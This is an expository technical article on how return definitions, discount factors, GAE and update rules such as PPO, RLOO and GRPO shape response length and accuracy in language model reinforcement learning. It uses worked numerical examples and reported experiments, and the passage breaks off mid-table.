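# How the definition of return shapes length, hedging and step counts in language model reinforcement learning

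## Rewards, returns and updates when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers. The model then writes its own responses to prompts, and its only feedback is a score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, trace the method's first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularised scores from a verifier, a program that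 checks whether the final answer is right.

Reinforcement learning uses the score for a whole response to raise or lower the probability of each of the hundreds or thousands of words in it. This involves technical choices, such as whether a late reward counts for less than an early one, and whether to sum or average over words. Some of these choices also favor responses that are longer, shorter or more confident than the task needs.

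### A response as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. Yang and colleagues lay out the standard way to describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, with parameters $\theta$. An episode is one complete response, including the reasoning, and ends when the model emits a special end-of-response token or reaches a length limit.

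This decision process is unusual compared with those in robotics or games. The next state is always the old text with the chosen token appended, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The model also largely controls when the episode ends, because stopping is one of its actions. Training can raise or lower the probability of stopping, which is why length so often changes as a side effect of training for something else.

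Rewards are usually sparse, with every token receiving zero except the last, which receives a single outcome reward. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the version common in mathematics, in which a verifier gives 1 if the finished text contains the correct solution and 0 otherwise. A reward model gives a real number instead, and some systems give a process reward for each step of reasoning.

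### Return, value and advantage

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total of the rewards from some point in the response onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $T$ is the last token, $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every token of delay. Tasks that never end need $\gamma$ below 1 to guarantee a finite sum. A response always ends, so its sum is finite even when $\gamma = 1$. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models use $\gamma = 1$ and that few researchers have tried other values.

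A model writes four responses to one mathematics prompt. Two are correct, at 200 and 800 tokens, and two are wrong, at the same lengths. The verifier gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from any token equals that reward, because each response has only one reward. An outcome return on its own therefore doesn't depend on length, whereas a discount factor below 1 would give the longer correct response a smaller return from its first token than the shorter one.

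This return does not depend directly on length, but a model that maximizes it will, and should, write longer responses if longer reasoning gets more answers right. Its independence from length applies only to the outcome reward. When developers train on human preferences with PPO (a method explained below), they normally add a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the starting model, as *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes. The return then has one term for each token in the response.

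Whether a return of 1 is good news depends on what the model would have achieved anyway. The value of a state is the return the model can expect from there, the action value is the same expectation once the next token is fixed, and the advantage is the difference:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose that after writing 100 tokens, the model would reach a correct answer three times in ten. The value at that point is 0.3. If the next token raises the chance of a correct answer to five in ten, that token has an advantage of 0.2.

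The basic update, called the policy gradient, adjusts the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Using the raw return instead of the advantage would give the same average update. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token adds zero in expectation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for language models. Subtracting a baseline does make the updates less noisy. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, uses the observed return, with or without a baseline.

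Nobody knows the true values, so some methods train a second network to predict them. Its output is a value estimate, and once there is one, training no longer has to rely on the final reward alone. It can compare the estimates on either side of a token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Putting an estimate in the place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. In the example above, $\delta_t$ is $0 + 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, which is the true advantage, but only because both estimates were right. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blended these one-step differences into what the field calls GAE:

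$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$ also runs from 0 to 1. At 0 only the one-step difference remains, while at 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The method alternates between two phases. First the current model writes a batch of responses, and GAE turns the rewards and value estimates into an advantage for every token. Then training makes several passes over that same batch. After the first adjustment the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so PPO weights each token by the ratio $\rho_t$ of its new probability to its old one, and caps the gain from moving that ratio:

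$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 10%, raising its probability above 12% no longer increases the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalized score was 0.82 with this cap and −0.39 without it. The cap seems to matter much less for language models, which start from a strong pretrained state. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it did no harm. The value network is a heavier burden, because it is typically another full-sized language model to hold in memory and train.

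REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, does without that network. Ahmadian and colleagues took it from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling and applied it to human preference training. The model writes $k$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other $k-1$:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Each of the two correct responses has an advantage of 2/3, because the other three rewards average 1/3, and each of the two wrong ones has an advantage of −2/3, because the other three average 2/3. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that the update averaged over many samples points along the true gradient of the expected total reward. This holds only for responses sampled from the current model. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based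 Deep Research Agents* (2025) treats reusing responses from an outdated model as a separate bias.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, also compares responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek chose it to simplify PPO and cut its resource use, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It keeps PPO's probability ratio and cap but computes the advantage from the group's rewards, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

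$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives this number. GRPO then averages the token terms within each response before averaging across responses, which also affects length. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (dividing by four, not three, in the variance), so the correct responses get +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

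| Response | Return (γ = 1) | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages depend only on the fraction of the group that is correct, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains. If only one of the four responses had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each of the others' about −0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. Because GRPO scores each response against the others in its group, developers often use far more samples per prompt than with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for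 a batch of 512.

Reinforcement learning usually uses a value network, but methods without one are now the default for language models. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. A language model can restart from the same prompt any number of times, so extra samples can reduce noise in place of a value network. Dropping the network also saves a lot of memory.

### One action per token, or one per response

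RLOO assigns credit to each response as a whole, so a response of 800 tokens could be treated as one decision instead of 800. Samineni and colleagues argue that the token-level process is degenerate because transitions are deterministic, the state is just the list of past actions, and GRPO gives every token equal credit for the outcome. On their account, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, which has one situation, one choice (here, a whole text) and one payoff.

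For the simplest methods, the update is the same whether the response is treated as a whole or token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole-response update as $(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and a baseline $b$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this update equals the sum of the token updates when every token has the advantage $R - b$.

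They come apart when training reuses old responses. The correct weight for a whole response is then the product of its tokens' probability ratios, while the token-level objective in effect uses their sum. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify this as a first-order approximation. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ tiny (a small deviation here, unrelated to the one-step difference in GAE), then

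$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The longer the response, the closer the ratios must be to 1 for the approximation to hold. If every ratio is 1.001, a 200-token response has a true weight of 1.22 and an approximate weight of 1.20, which is close enough. For an 800-token response, the true weight is 2.22 and the approximate weight is 1.80.

The whole-response and per-token views also differ when a learned value estimate judges partial responses. Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE on whole responses with a per-token version that had a learned baseline, using GPT-4 to judge the results against reference texts. On summarization, the whole-response version won 70.7% of comparisons and the per-token version won 70.4%. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another. This is fairly good evidence that the per-token view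 has no benefit in that setting. But where the paper reports lengths for these two methods, the responses averaged under 50 tokens, and it would be rash to assume the same result for reasoning that runs to thousands. For long reasoning, Yang and colleagues cite variants of PPO that clearly benefited from a learned value function. Zheng and colleagues are more pessimistic, and found reliable value models "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build in a general and scalable way. Without a value model, a single reward at the end of an 800-token response doesn't show which tokens contributed to it.

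The choice of what counts as an action also matters for length and step counts. When the whole response is a single action, there is no delay to discount, no partial text whose value must be estimated and no series of steps to sum over, unless the reward explicitly includes them. Treating tokens or reasoning steps as separate actions introduces all three, and each can create a side incentive.

### Preferences in the reward, the objective and the update

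If a model writes longer responses after training and the extra length does not help it solve problems, the cause might be a preference in the reward, where the scorer gives a correct 800-token answer a higher reward than a correct 200-token one. It might instead be an objective incentive, where the two answers get the same reward but the definition of the return favors the longer one. That preference would remain even if training maximized the return exactly, with unlimited data. Or it might be an update bias, where the returns are equal too and the preference comes from how the method estimates or weights the gradient.

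The same calculation can bias an update or be part of the objective, depending on which objective the developer declares. For example, Schulman and colleagues, in the 2015 paper on GAE, declare the undiscounted total reward as the goal and use a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 only to reduce noise, accepting that it biases the gradient. If a developer declares the discounted total as the goal, the same $\gamma$ is part of the objective.

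GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how the model's capacity is shared among prompts, but not which policy is best on a single prompt. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that RLOO weights the gradient by $p(1-p)$ and GRPO by its square root, which makes GRPO a biased estimator of the gradient of $p$. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a function that, like $p$ itself, is highest at $p = 1$. Relative to RLOO, GRPO scales up the gradient of a prompt solved one time in sixteen about twice as much as that of a prompt solved half the time.

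Researchers can easily bias an update without noticing. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, correctly derive the general policy gradient as a plain sum over actions. Their version for language models also divides by the response length, which does not follow from the derivation and is harmless only if all responses are equally long.

Each of these causes needs a different test. An experimenter can detect a preference in the reward without any training, by collecting finished responses, matching them for correctness, and checking whether the score varies with length. A 0/1 verifier rules out such a preference unless a length limit cuts responses off before the answer. To detect an objective incentive, one can calculate the returns of the four responses by hand and check whether equally good responses have equal returns. To measure its effect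 on a model, an experimenter changes the definition of the return and keeps the reward and the update rule fixed. Better gradient estimates should not remove that effect.

To test for an update bias, an experimenter keeps the reward and return fixed and changes the update rule. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics problems with a 0/1 verifier. They compared GRPO with a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO after its reward gains had slowed, but not under Dr. GRPO. Both runs used the same reward and return, so the update rule must account for the difference. Because the variant removes both divisions at once, this comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed.

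Using the same reward model does not always isolate the effect of the update method on length. Ahmadian and colleagues trained the same Llama-based dialogue model against the same reward model with several methods, and responses averaged 16.5 tokens under PPO and 60.6 under RLOO with four samples per prompt. But RLOO won 64.1% of its comparisons and PPO only 32.0%, so the two methods had not optimized the reward equally well. If the reward model gave longer replies higher scores, the better optimizer would produce longer replies even if its updates had no length bias. Separating update bias from better optimization would require comparing the methods at checkpoints where they had reached the same reward.

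## Discount factors and the preference for early or late endings

With a discount factor below 1, length becomes part of the objective even if the reward takes no account of it. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and its only reward, $R$, arrives with the last one. The return from the first token is then

$$G_1 = \gamma^{T-1} R$$

Each extra token multiplies the return by $\gamma$, which moves it closer to zero. This lowers the return when $R$ is positive, so the model does better by ending sooner, and raises it when $R$ is negative, so the model does better by ending later. When $R$ is zero, length makes no difference.

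The same formula describes a risk of interruption. Suppose there is no discounting, but after each token before the last, the response has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of being cut off and given a reward of 0. It must survive $T-1$ of these chances to receive $R$, so its expected return is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. Longer responses are more likely to be interrupted, so a model does better to finish early if its reward would be 1 and to keep writing if its reward would be −1.

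### The score for a wrong answer

At $\gamma = 0.999$ the multiplier is about 0.82 for a 200-token response and 0.45 for an 800-token one. The table applies it to the four responses from the running example, first with a reward of 0 for wrong answers and then with −1.

| Response | Return (wrong = 0) | RLOO advantage | Return (wrong = −1) | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 0.82 | +0.67 | 0.82 | +1.09 |
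| Correct, 800 tokens | 0.45 | +0.18 | 0.45 | +0.60 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 0 | −0.42 | −0.82 | −1.09 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | 0 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

The shorter correct response has the higher return in both cases. When wrong answers score 0, the two wrong responses have equal returns. When they score −1, the long wrong response has the higher return, and training lowers its probability less. On a problem it cannot solve, the model can then raise its return from −0.82 to about −0.14 by padding a wrong answer from 200 tokens to 2,000.

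Without discounting, the zero point of the reward scale would not matter. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward would add the same $c$ to every return, and the baseline would remove it. With discounting, the constant adds $c\gamma^{T-1}$ to the return, an amount that depends only on the response's length. If correct answers score 3 and wrong ones 2, the short wrong response has a return of 1.64 and the long correct one only 1.35, so the objective ranks a wrong answer above a right one. If correct answers score 0 and wrong ones −1, the return of a correct response is 0 at any length, but the return of a wrong response rises as it gets longer.

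Some developers use negative scores. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained with PPO and gave 1 for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the box and −1 for no boxed answer. Adding a discount to a scheme like this to save tokens would encourage shorter correct responses but also longer wrong ones.

### When accuracy comes first

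Even if wrong answers score 0, a discount can favor a model that is right less often. Suppose a model can answer a set of problems in a thorough style, which takes 800 tokens and solves 60% of them, or a quick style, which takes 200 tokens and solves 50%. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the expected return is 0.27 for the thorough style and 0.41 for the quick one, so training favors the quick style despite its lower accuracy. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the returns are 0.55 and 0.49, so training favors the thorough style. The two styles tie at about $\gamma = 0.9997$.

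Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that thresholds like this exist quite generally. They assume a 0/1 verifier and a length limit of $H$ tokens. Write $p(\pi)$ for the probability that a policy $\pi$ succeeds, $L(\pi)$ for the average length of its successful responses, and $\varepsilon$ for $1-\gamma$. A Taylor expansion of the expected return around $\gamma = 1$ gives

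$$J_\gamma(\pi) = p(\pi)\big(1 - \varepsilon\,(L(\pi)-1)\big) + \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2$$

Length appears only in terms that contain $\varepsilon$, so as $\gamma$ approaches 1, any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length. When two policies have the same accuracy, the leading terms cancel and the one with shorter outputs has the higher return.

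A policy is Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell's 1962 work, if it is optimal for every $\gamma$ from some threshold up to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses on average. They show that a threshold exists by noting that the difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in $\gamma$, so it crosses zero only finitely many times. With finitely many policies, there is a highest crossing below 1 across all pairs, and above it the order of the policies never changes.

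Practical settings can be far from this limit. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, which Ayoub and colleagues used for one benchmark, the bound on the remainder is about 2.1, more than the largest possible return. They also derive how close to 1 the discount factor must be, but the formula depends on the number of possible partial texts, which is enormous. In practice they search for the lowest $\gamma$ that doesn't reduce training accuracy.

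The assumption of finitely many policies also matters. Ayoub and colleagues justify it by always picking the most likely token when they test the model, which leaves finitely many possible behaviors. During training, though, the model samples its tokens, and its probabilities vary continuously. If the chance of success rises smoothly with length, any $\gamma$ below 1 lowers accuracy at least slightly. At $\gamma = 0.999$, another 100 tokens increase the discounted return only if they raise the chance of success by about a tenth of its current value, such as from 30% to just over 33%. A model that is already right 95% of the time can't improve that much, so discounting favors skipping a 100-token check even if the check would raise accuracy to 99%.

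### Discounting compared with a cost per token

A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty $c$ for each token after the first, which makes the return $R - c(T-1)$. For a correct response with a reward of 1, the discounted return is approximately $1 - (1-\gamma)(T-1)$ when $(1-\gamma)(T-1)$ is small, so the two methods give about the same return if $c = 1-\gamma$. Ayoub and colleagues call the methods equivalent in their setting and argue that their accuracy-first result extends to small per-token penalties.

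This holds in the limit, but discounting and a per-token cost diverge for long responses and for wrong ones. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a cost of $c = 0.001$ per token, a correct response of 200 tokens has a return of 0.82 under discounting and 0.80 under the cost. The returns are 0.45 and 0.20 at 800 tokens, and 0.14 and −1.00 at 2,000. A wrong response that scores 0 has a return of 0 under discounting at any length. Under the cost, its return is −0.20 at 200 tokens and −0.80 at 800, so the cost shortens wrong responses too.

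Discounting and the length penalty differ most on hard problems. Suppose 800 tokens of work give a 5% chance of success. With discounting, the expected return is about 0.02, so trying is better than giving up at once, which returns 0. With the length penalty, the expected return falls to about −0.75, and giving up is much better. Applying the penalty only to correct responses would remove this difference.

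Fatemi and colleagues prefer discounting for related reasons. They argue that a model penalized at each step may learn to stop early to limit the total penalty instead of solving the problem. The penalty per step must also be large enough to affect training but small enough that the total does not outweigh the reward for a correct answer. One value may not suit all problems, since they need responses of different lengths. Discounting avoids rewarding the model for stopping early instead of solving the problem, at least when wrong answers score 0, because a correct answer then always has a positive return.

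They offer this as an argument rather than an experimental result. They also warn that discounting shortens the model's effective horizon, so a correct answer at the end of long reasoning may have almost no influence on how the reasoning begins. They recommend lowering GAE's $\lambda$, a second source of decay, instead of $\gamma$.

### Experiments on short reasoning

To measure the effect, Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without a discount. Their reward for a response was

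$$\gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $K$ counts only the tokens between tags that mark the reasoning. The reward for correct formatting had no discount, and neither did the tokens of the final answer. Discounted runs produce less text from the same number of prompts, so where this mattered the researchers adjusted the number of samples to give both methods comparable amounts of text. They trained two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). They trained Microsoft's Phi-4 and the larger Qwen2.5 14B on a different set and tested them on four other benchmarks.

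| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
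| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The shortening is consistent and, for Phi-4, large. The stable accuracy needs more careful interpretation, because the researchers chose to report the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy matched or beat that of the undiscounted run. The results show that a suitable $\gamma$ existed for each model, but a developer who picks a value in advance may not choose a suitable one. Phi-4's gains on AMC and AIME are weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, since those tests have only 40 and 30 problems.

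Lowering $\gamma$ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy. Discounting per turn instead of per token can have similar effects. In *ProCredit* (2026), a factor of 0.95 led models to use fewer turns, with accuracy losses mainly on medium and hard tasks.

Discounting the entire response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the verifier needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from long numbers. Neither error raises the return, because an answer that fails the verifier gets no reward for correctness. The model most likely learned a general habit of brevity and applied it even where it did harm.

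A more serious failure is collapse, in which the model learns to stop early and loses the ability to reason. To prevent it, Ayoub and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself, which they replaced at regular intervals. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a collapse under a length penalty instead of a discount. At the harshest setting, verbose correct answers earned 0, the same as wrong ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned to give very short and mostly wrong answers, with an accuracy of 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. When verbose correct answers earned 0.5, accuracy was 28.8% and 82.2%. A discount that is too strong treats long correct answers almost as harshly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct answer of 800 tokens has a return of about 0.0003, hardly more than a wrong one.

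GRPO can also make a mild discount act like a strong one. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the returns. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, two with 200 tokens and two with 210. Without a discount, every advantage is zero. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the returns are 0.819 and 0.811, and after the division the shorter pair has an advantage of +1 and the longer pair −1. Correct and incorrect responses received these same advantages in the running example. RLOO, which does not divide, would give about +0.005 and −0.005. The discounted objective creates the preference for shorter responses, and GRPO's update rule amplifies it. This amplification may explain some of the shortening that Ayoub and colleagues measured.

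### Experiments on longer reasoning

The responses in those experiments averaged under 1,300 tokens, but reasoning models often write many thousands. A discount factor that is mild for short answers is severe for responses that long. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct response of 4,800 tokens has a return of only 0.008.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, proposed discounting the reward by the number of thinking tokens for reasoning models. They were concerned that if more searching keeps improving accuracy, a model trained without discounting has no reason to stop. They illustrated this with a model that samples several solutions and keeps the best. Its undiscounted score kept rising with the number of samples, while its discounted score rose and then fell. They also suggested training with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction such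 as "Work as quickly as possible", so that users could choose between speed and accuracy after training.

Kassenaar and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which the model uses its first token to choose one of three reasoning modes. Each mode has its own reward, because a single $\gamma$ would apply the same pressure to easy and hard problems. A correct answer earns $1.3\,\gamma_1^{L}$ in the quickest mode, $1.2\,\gamma_2^{L}$ in the short mode, and 1 at any length in the long mode, where $L$ is the number of tokens after the choice. A wrong answer earns 0. The quickest mode gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, the short mode from there to 3,000, and the long mode after that. These crossover points imply that $\gamma_1$ is about 0.9998 and $\gamma_2$ is about 0.9999. The researchers also removed the division by the standard deviation.

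The experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Averaged over three training runs, responses on MATH-500 fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model was more accurate in the quickest and short modes than in the long one, which suggests that it was sending harder problems to the long mode. The experiment shows that discounting can be part of a successful system for long reasoning. It doesn't isolate how much of the saving came from discounting, because the method also marks an answer wrong if it runs past 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode or 3,000 in the short one.

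In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) used a discount that depends on the length of each reasoning segment. At each segment boundary, they estimate the chance of success by making the model answer immediately several times. A segment earns a bonus for raising this chance, but the method first multiplies the new estimate by a factor that falls from 1 for very short segments to 0.9 for long ones. A long segment therefore loses little when success is still unlikely and more when the model has nearly solved the problem. The paper includes a proof that correct solutions of any length still have a higher total reward than wrong ones.

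On Qwen3-4B, the method with a length discount averaged 77.5% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks with 7,404 tokens, while plain GRPO averaged 74.4% with 9,650. A related method that uses the same kind of success estimates, but no length discount, averaged 74.2% with 8,295 tokens. The related method therefore achieved more than half of the token saving over GRPO without the discount, and it also differs from the discounted method in other ways.

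### Separate discount factors for different rewards

In the GRPO experiments, the discount multiplied the reward for the whole response, so every token of an 800-token correct response had the same return, 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.999$. PPO normally computes a separate return $\gamma^{T-t}R$ for each token $t$. The first token then has a return of 0.45, a token halfway through about 0.67, and the last token 1. These updates no longer follow the gradient of the discounted objective, which is

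$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-1}R\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{T-1}R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

and gives every token the same weight. Per-token discounting thus adds an update bias to the objective incentive, because early tokens receive less credit than late ones.

Less credit for distant tokens can be useful if a reward concerns only the last few words. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO after first teaching it to imitate a model that reasons at length. They used a reward for correctness at the end and a penalty of 0.05 on each token in a repeated passage. They expected the penalty to work best if it fell mainly on the tokens close to the repetition, so they gave each kind of reward $m$ its own discount factor (with $\lambda = 1$):

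$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a token 100 places before a repetition receives 37% of the penalty, and a token 1,000 places before it receives almost none. The table shows accuracy in percent for each pair of factors. TheoremQA tests university-level science and mathematics, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
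|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the repetition penalty helps modestly. A factor of 0.999 beat no discount on three of the four tests, but a factor of 0.99 did so on only one. Discounting the correctness reward did much more damage. With a factor of 0.99 for both rewards, the model did worse on every test than it had before reinforcement learning.

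With a lower discount factor for correctness, the model also wrote "alternatively," more often and dropped approaches that did not lead quickly to an answer. In one excerpt, while solving $p(p(x)) = x$ for a quadratic $p$, the model considers whether $p$ is invertible, then whether to look for the roots of $p(p(x)) - x$, and leaves each idea after a sentence or two. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible. This fits the arithmetic, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a token 500 places before the answer receives less than 1% of the reward.

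These runs cannot isolate the effect of discounting, because the correctness reward already depended on length. It fell from 2 to 1 as correct responses grew longer and rose from −10 to 0 as wrong ones did. Discounting negative scores further encourages long wrong responses. It also weakens the penalty of 10 for reaching the length limit of about 14,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 0.999$, less than a millionth of that penalty reaches the first token. This early case of combining discounting with length terms in the reward went badly, and Yang and colleagues list the interaction between the two as an open question.

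## Value estimates and how far the final reward reaches back

When PPO trains a language model, the final reward may have almost no direct influence on a response's early tokens, even with γ at 1. This is because of λ, which controls how much GAE relies on the observed reward instead of value estimates. If the estimates are wrong, training can make responses shorter or longer even though neither the reward nor the return depends on length.

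### How GAE passes back a single reward

Suppose γ = 1 and the only reward, $R$, arrives with the last token, $T$. For every earlier token, the one-step difference $\delta_t$ is then just the change in the value estimate, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. For the last token it is $R - V(s_T)$. Putting these differences into the GAE formula and collecting the terms gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

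A token's advantage is a weighted average of the real reward $R$ and the later value estimates, minus the value estimate before the token. The weights in the average add up to 1.

For the first token, the weight on the real reward is $\lambda^{T-1}$. At λ = 0.95, a common default, this is about 4 in 100,000 for a response of 200 tokens and effectively zero for one of 800. Over half of the weight falls on the first 14 value estimates after the token, and 99% on the first 90. Training therefore makes the first words of an 800-token response more likely if the value estimate rises soon afterwards, regardless of whether this particular answer was right.

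Schulman and colleagues point out in the GAE paper that setting λ below 1 biases the update only when the value function is inaccurate. At λ = 1, the value function serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise to the update but don't bias it.

### How a wrong estimate becomes a preference about length

When a model ends its response, it receives the real reward immediately, and GAE counts that reward in full. When the model keeps writing, GAE mostly uses value estimates in place of the reward, so an error in those estimates affects the return calculated for continuing but not for stopping.

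Suppose a model is partway through a problem with a 0/1 reward. It will be right 30% of the time if it answers now and 50% of the time if it reasons for another 500 tokens first. The true value of continuing is 0.5, but the value network gives the same wrong estimate for all unfinished text. The table shows the average advantage of each choice, assuming the answer takes one token.

| Value estimate | λ | Answer now | Continue |
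|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (too low) | 0.95 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 (too high) | 0.95 | −0.4 | 0 |
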